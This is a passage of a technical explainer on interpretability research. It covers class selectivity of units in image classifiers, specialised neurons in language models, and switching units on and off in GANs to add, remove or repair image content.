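Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a picture's correct class, so it is close to 0 when the network is confident and right. The researcher fixes α before training. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and α = 0 gives ordinary training.

Suppose α is −1, the cross-entropy is 2.0 and the mean selectivity is 0.4. The loss is then 2.4. Halving the selectivity lowers the loss as long as it raises the cross-entropy by less than 0.2.

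Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity over the units in each layer, then averaged the layers. In a plain average over all units, the deeper layers of these networks would dominate because they have more units. For example, if one layer has 64 units with a mean selectivity of 0.2 and another has 512 units with a mean of 0.6, averaging by layer gives 0.4, while averaging over all 576 units gives 0.56. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

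### Accuracy with less and more selectivity

They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 20 copies with different random starting weights.

| Network | Mean selectivity, ordinary training | Mean selectivity, with penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
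| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | about 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

For ResNet18, the best setting raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Pushing its mean selectivity below about 0.10 did increasing harm.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest values of α tested. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Ordinary training therefore already gave these networks about as much selectivity as they could have without losing accuracy.

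Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simpler explanations for the harm. The first was that a positive α in effect made ResNet20 smaller, because it left many units that never activated. They eliminated these dead units by replacing the rectifier with a "leaky" version that lets through part of each negative total, but accuracy still collapsed. The second explanation was that a unit could get a high score by staying at zero for nearly every picture. But when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units were still active for more than 80% of pictures.

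The effect on accuracy also depended on which layers the penalty was applied to. Applying it to only the first three layers reproduced much of the effect. Applying it to only the last three raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point and lowered ResNet20's, so selectivity seems to be more useful near the output.

The 2-point gain is the weaker part of the evidence that selectivity is harmful, because only one of the three networks, ResNet18, showed it. ResNet18 still misclassified nearly half the test pictures, and other constraints during training might also have helped it. It is a more reliable finding that all three networks could lose most of their selectivity with little drop in accuracy.

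### Selectivity in combinations of units

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units, without losing any of it. For example, if unit a responds with 6 to beds and 0 to trees, and unit b does the reverse, each has a selectivity of 1. The network could replace them with two units that compute 2a + b and a + 2b. These respond with 12 and 6 to beds, and with 6 and 12 to trees, so each has a selectivity of (12 − 6) / (12 + 6), or 0.33. The next layer can still recover a by doubling the first unit's response, subtracting the second's and dividing by 3.

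Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for the weighted sums of one layer's units that best match weighted sums of another's. The resulting distance between two layers is 0 if each just remixes the other, as in the example. Even two networks trained in the same way differ somewhat because of their random starting weights, so they measured that distance as a baseline. At every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18, networks trained with the penalty were further from ordinary networks than from one another, so the penalty had done more than remix the units.

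The second check is more direct, because the distance doesn't show that the difference was in selectivity. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of the units that maximized selectivity, then measured that selectivity on new pictures. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity had decreased in combinations of units as well as in single units.

The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum barely changed. This is unsurprising, because the output layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units below it, and a network can't be accurate unless some of these sums are selective.

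### Corrupted and adversarial images

Selectivity may also affect how robust a network is to altered images. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) took networks trained with the same penalty and tested them on natural corruptions, such as blur, and on adversarial perturbations.

Lowering selectivity made networks more accurate on pictures with natural corruptions. In ResNet18, average accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 13.5% to 17% at α = −2, and accuracy improved for all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15 types, and ResNet20 on 14 of the 19 in its own test set. The results were similar after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy on clean pictures.

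Adversarial perturbations gave the opposite result. The more selective networks kept more of their accuracy under strong attacks, but did worse under very weak ones because they had been less accurate to begin with.

Training networks to be more robust also changed the selectivity of their units. Training on adversarial images raised it, while the AugMix training method lowered it slightly.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that a less selective network gives an attacker more units to manipulate. Spreading class information over many units dilutes the effect of a natural corruption, which is untargeted, but an attack is computed to change the network's answer and can alter many units at once. In support of this, they found that a small change to the pixels altered the output more in the less selective networks, and that the units in these networks were more consistently sensitive to such changes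 across pictures.

They also counted how many independent directions were needed to describe 95% of the variation in a layer's activations. In early layers, less selective networks needed more directions, and adversarial perturbations raised the number more than natural corruptions did. These are correlations, since the experiments did not vary the number of directions separately from selectivity.

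Neither more nor less selectivity helped on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

### Selective units early in training

Ordinary training produces a lot of selectivity, which is odd if selectivity is largely unnecessary. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for an explanation in the first epochs (passes through the training data) of training ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They divided the network into four consecutive groups of layers and tracked the mean selectivity of each group.

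Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups during the first epoch. In the first three, it fell within a few epochs and settled at a lower level. In the last group, it stayed high throughout training.

The researchers then ablated units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third groups, this did more harm, relative to the network's current accuracy, in early epochs than in later ones. The second group showed this pattern less clearly. But in all three of these groups, removing units at random did more harm at every stage than removing the most selective ones. The last group was the only one where removing the most selective units first did more harm than removing units at random.

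To test whether the early rise helped the network learn, Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity in the first three groups with α = −20. The network learned much less well when the penalty was on from the start, and it had not recovered after 60 epochs. If the penalty began in the second epoch or later, the network did almost as well as one without it. A network penalised only for the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20, so early suppression delays learning but does not permanently damage the network.

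The researchers call the selective units found in a finished network vestigial, meaning left over from this early phase. As an explanation, they propose that an untrained network is close to linear, so early layers can pass crude class information almost directly to the last ones. Early and late layers had unusually similar activations in the first epochs, but the researchers present the explanation as speculation.

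Differences in penalty strength explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and the networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained successfully with a penalty from the start. ResNet18 did best at α = −1, and in ResNet-50 a penalty of that strength made little difference when applied from the start. The harm appeared at −5 and became large at −10 and −20. A mild penalty still leaves some selectivity, which may be enough to get training started.

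A very strong penalty could also disrupt an untrained network for reasons other than the loss of selectivity. Before training, a network that gives each of 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, so the first updates would reduce selectivity at least as strongly as they reduce errors. The timing clearly matters, since the same penalty did little harm an epoch later, but rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also hurt the network. As a control, a penalty of similar size on an unrelated property would show whether the early phase is sensitive to losing selectivity or to any strong interference.

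### Unnecessary and unused

An ordinary network can rely on its selective units even though networks can learn to do without them. Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet relied heavily on one unit to recognise waterfalls, and that would still be true if another AlexNet had learned to recognise them without such a unit.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that studying the class selectivity of single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. Their results justify the narrower warning that finding selective units doesn't show that they are why a network performs well.

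The penalty also acts on class selectivity, and its effect on units for concepts such as snow or beds is hard to know. A unit for a concept can respond to every class in which the concept occurs. If a unit responds with 10 to one of 200 classes and with 0 to the others, its selectivity index is 1. If it responds with 10 to 20 of the classes, the index is still 0.83, and if it responds to 100, the index is 0.34. The penalty would therefore affect units for uncommon concepts almost as much as units for a single class, but units for common concepts much less. Dissecting the trained networks would show which concept units had survived, but none of these experiments included dissection.

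Other kinds of selectivity may matter more. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita on units that respond to edges at a particular angle. Networks with more of this selectivity generalised better, and removing the units most selective for angle did more harm than removing the least selective ones.

All these networks were image classifiers, and most were small. Leavitt and Morcos say that applying their penalty to data with many classes is an open problem. Ranadive and colleagues applied it to data with 1,000 classes, but they exempted the last group of layers, where selectivity seems to matter most.

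### Suppressing specialised neurons in language models

The nearest experiments on transformers use a different measure. Monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, seem to be rarer in larger language models. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning from Emergence* that this decline is one reason larger models perform better. They switched off neurons that respond to French text in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. The loss on French rose much less in the model with 6.9 billion weights than in the one with 70 million.

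Backup components could produce the same pattern. A larger model may have more neurons that carry information about French, and losing one would then do little harm, even if it were highly specialised.

Class selectivity requires labels, which ordinary text doesn't have, so Wang and colleagues score how unusual each activation is for its neuron:

score = (activation − mean)² / variance

An activation four standard deviations from the neuron's mean scores 16. The score takes little compute during training, but it measures rarity, so a neuron that activates rarely for several unrelated reasons would score as high as one that activates only for French.

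According to their analysis, blocking the high-scoring neurons would backfire because training would then make those neurons more specialised. Their method instead reduces how strongly the neurons activate and trains later layers to rely on them less. They report that it improved several networks, including the language model BERT and the image model Swin-Transformer.

In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to the initial training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They concede that the original score lacked experimental support, and they tested it on neurons that another method had identified as monosemantic. These neurons scored much higher on text containing their feature than on other text. Across six model sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, the scores of randomly chosen neurons depended less on any one feature in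 larger models.

To measure mistakes, Wang and colleagues introduced the false killing rate, which is the share of suppressed activations that occur on text without the feature the neuron responds to most. Suppressing more neurons has a stronger effect but risks suppressing more of the wrong activations.

They report that the new method is effective and efficient in these larger models. This makes it plausible that language models can also work with fewer specialised neurons. The result does not replicate the experiments on image classifiers, because rarity and class selectivity are different properties. The trend with model size is also only a correlation, as larger models differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

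### Falsifiable claims about units

The selectivity experiments are part of a broader argument about how to study networks. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Pictures are especially risky because they can give a strong feeling of understanding even when they are inaccurate. For example, activation maximisation may produce a plain grey square for a neuron that responds to random visual noise, and the square looks nothing like the noise that activates it.

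One of their two case studies is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to the network's answer. Earlier researchers had replaced all the network's weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, which people also find important, but they revealed little about the network.

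The other case study is single units. Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network) and show how to make it testable. No experiment could refute the claim as written, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The prediction that selective neurons exist is testable, but their existence wouldn't show that they matter. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers accuracy.

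Their strongest version makes two competing predictions. If networks rely on single units, ablating a curve-selective unit should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to the unit's selectivity. If they rely more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. Zhou and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared units with rotated directions, but their directions were random rather than selective for a feature.

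Freiesleben accepts the argument and bases a definition on it. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present, and if removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He names Chris Olah and colleagues, and Räz, on the opposing side. Olah and colleagues hold that individual units store separate concepts. Räz finds the evidence for this compelling but wants researchers to combine more methods.

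Freiesleben thinks that the existing evidence does not meet the second half of his definition. For example, he expects that removing all 37 ResNet units labelled "airplane" would only slightly impair the network's recognition of airplanes. That is a guess, and it is doubtful because Zhou and colleagues caused large losses by removing ten units per class. But they chose those units by how much harm their removal did, not by their labels, so the experiment he describes would still be worth running.

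Freiesleben considers generative models more promising than classifiers because generating data requires a richer set of concepts than classifying it. Leavitt and Morcos cite *GAN Dissection* as a good example of a strong hypothesis. It predicted that changing particular units would control whether things such as windows appear in the image, which is a stronger claim than that the units are active when windows are present.

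## Switching units off and on in a generative adversarial network

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues switched units off and on to test whether particular units control which objects appear in an image. They used several Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. They also used the method to repair flawed images and to build a painting tool.

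### The average causal effect

The researchers generate two versions of an image from each random input. In f(0, R), they ablate the chosen units in one layer, and in f(k, R), they insert the same units at a high value k. For doors, k is each unit's mean activation at positions where the generated images show a door. A segmentation model then marks the door pixels in both versions.

The average causal effect is the difference between the two versions, averaged over many images and positions and divided by how common the concept usually is:

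average causal effect = (share of pixels with units on − share with units off) / usual share

Suppose doors cover 4% of the pixels when the units are on, 1% when they are off, and 2% in ordinary output. The effect is (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. Dividing by the ordinary coverage makes effects on rare and common concepts comparable. If sky usually covers 30% of the pixels, the same difference of 3 points gives an effect of 0.1.

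A single score doesn't show how much each intervention contributes. In the example, switching the units off removes half of the usual door pixels, which adds 0.5 to the score, and forcing them on doubles the usual number, which adds 1. Another set of units could also score 1.5 if forcing them on raised the share of door pixels to 5% and switching them off left it at the usual 2%.

### Searching for a set of units

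Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they had to search for sets of units. They could not try every set, because a layer of 512 units has about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20.

Instead, they gave every unit a weight α between 0 and 1, which sets how strongly the experiment intervenes on it. If a is the unit's normal activation, then

- the "off" version uses (1 − α)a
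- the "on" version uses αk + (1 − α)a

With a = 3, k = 10 and α = 0.5, the unit's value is 1.5 in the "off" version and 6.5 in the "on" version. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, and a weight of 1 gives the full intervention. Because the effect now changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can adjust all 512 at once. It minimises

loss = −(average causal effect) + λ‖α‖

where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large weights. Each unit's starting weight is its IoU for the concept, divided by the highest IoU of any unit.

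Few positions in a church picture are suitable for a door, so the search uses equal numbers of positions that already have a door and positions that have none but would have one if all 512 units were set to k. After the search, the researchers keep only the 20 units with the largest weights.

The researchers added the penalty to obtain a minimal set of units, but it penalises the size of the weights, not the number of units. The penalty is 1 for one unit with a weight of 1, but only about 0.71 for two units with weights of 0.5. When two units have the same effect, it therefore favours using both at half strength. The set is small mainly because the researchers kept only 20 units, a number they fixed to compare objects and generators on equal terms.

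Bau and colleagues compared this ranking of units with a ranking by IoU in the church generator, and report that the units chosen by the search had a stronger effect on trees. In their 2020 study, however, they went back to choosing units by IoU. Choosing by IoU is a better test of whether units that track a concept also produce it, because the choice doesn't depend on what the intervention does. The search tests whether any small set of units controls the concept.

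### Removing trees, people and windows

In the 2020 study, the researchers zeroed the 20 units that had the highest IoU for trees in layer 4 of the church generator. Across 10,000 random images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings and other objects stayed the same, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

Where a tree had covered part of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows. Layer 4 represents the image on an 8 by 8 grid, so each position corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels in the final picture. The other 492 units at a position can carry information about a wall while the tree units carry information about the tree in front of it.

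Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had already computed details of the building that the tree then hid. But once the tree units were off, the later layers could instead have filled the gap by extending the surrounding wall. The generator can draw the building without the tree in both cases, but the hidden details existed before the ablation only in the first. Checking whether the wall's activations in layer 4 predict the particular windows that appear might settle which explanation is right, but comparing those activations with the ones behind other trees wouldn't.

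Some objects were harder to remove. In *GAN Dissection*, the researchers searched for five sets of 20 units in a generator of conference rooms and measured the effect of ablating each set on 1,000 images. They could remove most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared.

How easily windows could be removed also depended on the type of scene. Across generators for five types of scene, windows were easiest to remove from conference rooms. In bedrooms, they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them.

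Bau and colleagues suggest that some objects are harder to remove than others because nearly all the training pictures of that kind of room include them. Conference rooms have chairs almost by definition, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator may never have learned to draw a conference room without chairs or a bedroom without windows.

Their experiments don't test this hypothesis, and redundancy could produce the same results. In a generator of dining rooms, for example, 31 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables, so removing 20 would leave at least 11. Removing larger sets would help distinguish the two explanations. A more direct test would be to train two generators, one on ordinary conference rooms and one on a collection where half the rooms have no chairs, and compare how easily ablation removes the chairs.

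### Adding doors

The researchers added a door by forcing 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator to fixed high values at a single position. The same values produced different doors, each with an orientation, size, material and style that matched its building. If the position already had a door, the door became larger.

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried to add a door at every position in 10,000 images and counted the new door pixels. This time they chose the 20 units by IoU and set each one to its firing threshold from dissection. At most positions, no door appeared. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of a window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or the sky.

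Turning on the 20 units doesn't always produce a door. In the notation f(k, R), the setting k is the same everywhere, so R, the rest of the layer, determines whether a door appears and what it looks like.

The researchers traced the change through the generator. They divided the change in each channel by that channel's usual size to compare layers. The change grew until layer 12. At the last layer measured, it was larger around buildings than around trees and sky, although the intervention had been identical.

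*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, describes later layers as able to "veto" a door in the wrong place. The word suggests that these layers actively suppress the door, but they may instead draw a door only when they receive signals for both a door and a wall. A door signal in the sky would then fail because the wall signal is missing. The tracing experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers list the mechanism as an open question.

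Bau and colleagues argue on the project's website that their results show the generator has learned something about composition, rather than just replaying memorised images. The fact that one setting of the units produced many different doors supports this. It is less clear how general this skill is, because the generator's training images included a great many church doors.

### Removing visual artefacts

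Generators sometimes produce artefacts such as stains, transparent walls or distorted faces. To find units responsible for them, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images, looked at the ten that activated each unit most, and marked the units whose ten images had noticeable artefacts. They found 20 such units among the 512 in layer 4 in about ten minutes.

They measured the effect of ablating these units with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image classifier first converts every image into a list of numbers. FID then measures how much the two collections differ in the averages of these numbers and in how the numbers vary, separately and together. If there were only one number per image, the score would be

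FID = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

For real images with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives 3² + 1² = 10. A lower FID is better. The measure is widely used, but it relies on a classifier trained on ImageNet, and *An Analytical Dive into What FID is Measuring* (2022) notes that such classifiers focus more on local texture than on overall shape. A badly shaped object with realistic texture may therefore raise FID only slightly.

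| Units ablated | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |
| 20 units that people chose | 27.14 |
| 20 units that an automatic score chose | 27.6 |
| Both sets together (30 units) | 26.1 |

People also compared the images before and after ablation. They preferred the repaired version in 72.4% of judgements, against 49.9% when the researchers ablated 20 random units in the same layer. The improvement therefore depended on which units were switched off.

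However, Bau and colleagues measured FID on 10,000 images that they chose because the artefact units were highly active in them. These images probably had far more artefacts than ordinary output, so the improvement for a typical image would be smaller. They say that their simple change beats state-of-the-art GANs, but a score on selected images isn't comparable with other generators' scores on ordinary ones.

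The selection also makes the random units a weaker control. The artefact units were unusually active in these images, but the random units may not have been, so setting the random units to zero probably changed the images less. Ablating 20 ordinary units that were just as active would be a stricter comparison.

The 2019 summary gives different figures for the same kind of test. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and people preferred the repaired version 79.0% of the time. This is a 39% reduction in FID, compared with 37% in the table, so the relative improvement seems fairly stable.

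### Finding artefact units automatically

The automatic score in the table is an FID for each unit. The researchers generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated the unit most, and compared those with 50,000 real photographs. Most units scored well, but a few stood out with bad scores. Of the 20 worst, 10 were among the 20 that people had chosen. Two random sets of 20 from 512 units would share less than one unit on average.

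A unit can get a bad score even when its images are realistic, because 10,000 realistic pictures of one unusual subject will also differ from the full range of photographs. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (Tousi, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator of church images in which one unit had the fifth-worst score among 512 units, but the images that activated it looked natural.

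As an alternative, Tousi and colleagues tried the discriminator from a face generator's training, which had learned to tell real images from generated ones. Its scores for flawed and normal images overlapped too much to separate the two.

They instead labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or flawed, and trained a classifier to distinguish normal images, flawed images and real photographs. A technique called Grad-CAM then highlighted the regions of each flawed image that led the classifier to classify it as flawed. Each unit's defective score is the IoU between the regions where it fires and the highlighted regions, averaged over the flawed images. This is network dissection with "defect" as the concept and Grad-CAM's regions in place of hand-drawn outlines.

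Ablating the 20 units with the highest defective scores in one layer fixed some errors, such as unnatural shadows, but not others, such as a hole in a church wall. Several units could produce the same type of defect, and the top 20 didn't include all of them. In one picture, the researchers removed a texture error by ablating 15 units they had selected by hand for that error.

Ablating more units removes more defects but also removes good content. In one picture, a stain in the corner shrank as the researchers ablated more units, but the trees and the church got worse. FID also rose steeply when they ablated many units.

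To soften this trade-off, Tousi and colleagues spread the correction over several layers and reduced the units' activations without setting them all to zero. In each of the first six convolutional layers, they took the 20% of units with the highest defective scores and multiplied their activations by

0.9 × (1 − defective score)

with the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A unit with a score of 1 goes to zero, and one with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its activation. Each layer receives the corrected output of the one before. Continuing into deeper layers made the images worse.

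The table gives the FID for 1,000 flawed images from each of three generators. The last row gives the FID for 1,000 images that people labelled normal.

| Correction | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
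| Defective score, several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The correction over several layers closed about 94% of the gap between flawed and normal churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces. Choosing units by FID made faces worse and did more harm than choosing them at random.

Human raters were more positive about the faces. Of 500 corrected images from each generator, they judged 53% of the faces, 54.5% of the churches and 46.8% of the bedrooms to be normal. They also saw an improvement in 86% to 96% of the images. The percentages judged normal may be slightly too high, because the raters relabelled only corrected images, and some borderline images might have passed a second inspection without any correction.

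The method also changed things that were not defects. When correcting a portrait with a flawed background, it sometimes removed the person's glasses, and in other cases it changed the angle of a face or the structure of a church. Tousi and colleagues suspect that their classifier had learned to associate glasses with flaws. Another version of the method limits changes to the region that the classifier highlights in each image, but it can't fix defects outside that region.

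### Rarely active neurons

Labelling thousands of images is slow, so later work looked for signs of artefacts in the activations. Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, propose a measure they call local activation. Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, use a simpler measure, the share of generated images in which a neuron's activation is above zero. They use "neuron" to mean a single position in a feature map, whereas "unit" has so far meant the whole map.

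They worked with StyleGAN2, a later generator of faces, and estimated this share for every neuron from 30,000 images. In three early layers, they set to zero every neuron that is active in at most 30% of images. On 1,300 flawed faces, FID fell from 48.9 to 29.6. When they switched off a random 30% of the active neurons in the same layers, FID rose to 178.0. Removing neurons that are active in more than 70% of images raised FID to 155.1 and destroyed the basic structure of the faces.

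The method needs no labels to choose neurons, but it has two settings, the 30% limit and the choice of layers. The researchers compared 24 combinations of these settings on the labelled images and reported the best. In the same three layers, a 50% limit still improved FID, to 38.5, but a 70% limit worsened it to 277.7. Someone using the method on a new generator would need a way to check these settings.

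Rare activity may also indicate something unusual that isn't a mistake. To test this, Choi and colleagues sorted 50,000 generated faces by how many rarely active neurons each used and compared the top 2,000 with the bottom 2,000. They measured precision, the share of generated images that are close to real ones, and recall, the share of real images that are close to generated ones.

| StyleGAN2 faces | Precision | Recall |
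|---|---|---|
| Most rarely active neurons | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Fewest rarely active neurons | 0.91 | 0.22 |

The faces with few rarely active neurons were more realistic but covered less than half as much of the variety in real photographs. The same pattern appeared in all six combinations of generator and training set. Tousi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ablated more units, and it may be hard to avoid. If most of a generator's mistakes occur in unusual images, suppressing the neurons involved will remove good unusual images along with bad ones.

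### Painting with units

The units can also be used to edit images. Bau and colleagues built a painting tool in which the user chooses a concept, such as "tree", "door" or "dome", instead of a colour. Each concept is linked to the 20 units with the highest IoU for it. Brush strokes turn these units on where the user paints, and the eraser sets them to zero. The remaining layers then redraw the picture.

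In one example, a user replaced a church's steeple with a dome by marking only where the dome should go. The generator supplied the dome's shape, its shading and the join with the roof. Users can also combine several edits in one picture.

Context makes the edits realistic but also limits the user's control. The tool can't easily put a door in the sky, and the user can't specify exactly what a door should look like. Bau and colleagues describe the tool as one of the first GAN-based image editors, and the first to let users paint concepts by directly changing neuron activations.

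### How widely the results apply

The experiments show that small sets of units can control objects, but they provide less evidence that a single unit controls each object. The website gives examples of single units that draw trees, domes, grass and towers, but the painting tool uses 20 units for each concept. The 20 tree units accounted for only about half the tree pixels.

The segmentation model also affects the results, because it both helps choose the units and measures how well they work. The search maximises the number of pixels that the model marks as the concept, so a change that confuses the model could score well. For example, if ablation distorts a tree until the model no longer recognises it, the tree counts as removed although a person might still see one. Bau and colleagues collected human judgements for the artefact repair, but they relied on the segmentation model to measure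 how many objects they had added or removed.

Each generator had also learned only one type of scene, from a very large collection of images (1.26 million photographs for the church generator). *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes how GANs trained on few images often reproduce their training set or generate little variety. Whether such generators develop units that a user can edit is a separate question. A generator trained on many types of scene might also need the same units for different purposes in different scenes.

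Units in Progressive GANs matched over 40% more distinct concepts when the discriminator was given statistics about a whole batch of images. Adding a normalisation step to the generator then raised the number of matching units by 19%.

Methods that rank units once for all images don't transfer easily to newer designs. StyleGAN2 adjusts its convolution weights for every image, so Tousi and colleagues had to score its units separately for each one. Their correction lowered FID on 100 flawed faces only slightly, from 117.91 to 113.08.

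## Editing through single channels and neurons in later image generators

StyleGAN2 adjusts its channels for each image using a set of numbers. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) found in *StyleSpace Analysis* that changing just one of these numbers can turn hair grey or add an earring. By comparison, the painting tool for Progressive GANs used 20 units for each concept.

### Style channels

In StyleGAN2, a few fully connected layers turn the random input z into a list of 512 numbers, w. Each convolutional layer then uses w to compute one number per channel, called a style parameter, which scales the weights applied to that channel. Raising a style parameter strengthens its channel's effect wherever the channel is active. A generator of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 6,048 style parameters for its feature maps. It has another 3,040 for the layers that convert feature maps into colours,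 but these only change the overall colouring.

Wu and colleagues tested whether single parameters correspond to single attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, scored them with classifiers for attributes such as grey hair or smiling, and trained simple models to predict 31 attributes from z, from w or from the style parameters. In the table, disentanglement is 1 if each number relates to at most one attribute, and completeness is 1 if each attribute depends on at most one number.

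| Predicted from | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 |

These scores show that style parameters track attributes. To find out what each one changes in the picture, the researchers computed a gradient map, which shows how much each part of the image would change if the parameter rose slightly. A segmentation model marked regions such as hair and mouth in the same image. For each region, they kept the positions with the highest gradients, as many as the region has, and computed

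overlap = positions shared with the region / (positions in the region)²

Dividing by the square of a region's area favours small regions. Suppose hair covers 200 positions of a 32-by-32 grid and the gradient map overlaps 160 of them. The hair then scores 160 / 200², or 0.004. If a mouth covers 20 positions and the map overlaps 12 of them, it scores 12 / 20², or 0.03. The mouth scores higher, although the map covers 60% of it and 80% of the hair.

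The researchers repeated this for 1,000 images. They called a channel locally active if the same region had the highest overlap in most images and no other region did so more than half as often. Of the 6,048 channels in the face generator, 1,871 were locally active, most of them for clothes or hair. A generator of car images had 913 locally active channels out of 5,952, and a generator of bedroom images had 421 out of 5,376.

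A gradient map shows where the picture would change, which is closer to what an editor wants to know than where a unit fires, which is what network dissection shows. However, the map only describes small changes, and a channel that passes the test may still have weaker effects elsewhere. Wu and colleagues therefore also looked at the edited pictures. They examined the ten most localised channels for each part of the face, and judged that all ten for eyebrows controlled something meaningful, but only four of the ten for ears did. One ear channel changed whether the ear was visible, and another changed its shape.

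### Finding a channel for a chosen attribute

Someone who wants to edit grey hair can start from examples. For each example, the researchers measured how far every style parameter lay from its mean over all generated images, in standard deviations. They then ranked the channels by

relevance = size of the mean difference / standard deviation of the differences

If a parameter is on average 3 standard deviations above normal in grey-haired faces, and these differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, its relevance is 6. A parameter that is on average 1 standard deviation above normal, with differences that have a standard deviation of 1, has a relevance of 1.

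Wu and colleagues ranked channels for each of 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples per attribute, and inspected the top 30 by hand. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute cleanly, and for 14 of those the top-ranked channel did so. Grey hair had one such channel, while bangs had eight, each for a different hairstyle. They found no such channel for the other ten attributes, which included "young" and "chubby". Making a face look younger takes several changes at once, because wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own channels. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the search missed channels that gradient maps had already revealed.

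A user needs far fewer than 1,000 examples to find a channel that controls an attribute. In a test on smiles, sideburns and grey hair, a correct channel ranked in the top five more than 92% of the time with 20 examples, when the search was limited to channels active in the right region.

An edit should also leave other attributes unchanged. Wu and colleagues measure how much they change with attribute dependency. They divide the change in each other attribute's classifier score by that score's standard deviation, then average the results. Suppose an edit that turns hair grey changes the wrinkle score by 0.2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the glasses score by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 3. The attribute dependency over those two attributes is (0.2/1 + 0.3/3) / 2, or 0.15.

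They compared single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN, two methods that change many channels together, and adjusted each edit so that the target attribute's score changed by the same amount. Single channels had the lowest attribute dependency for gender, grey hair and lipstick at every strength tested. All three attributes have a clean channel, so the result is little evidence about attributes without one.

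Classifier errors also limit the measure. A classifier trained on real faces often misses lipstick on a man because it has learned to associate lipstick with women. The researchers therefore used changes in the classifiers' scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

### What a real photograph requires

All these edits start from an image that the generator made, so its internal values are known. Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which means finding internal values that reproduce the photograph. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (Bau, Strobelt and colleagues, 2020) did this to use the painting tool on photographs.

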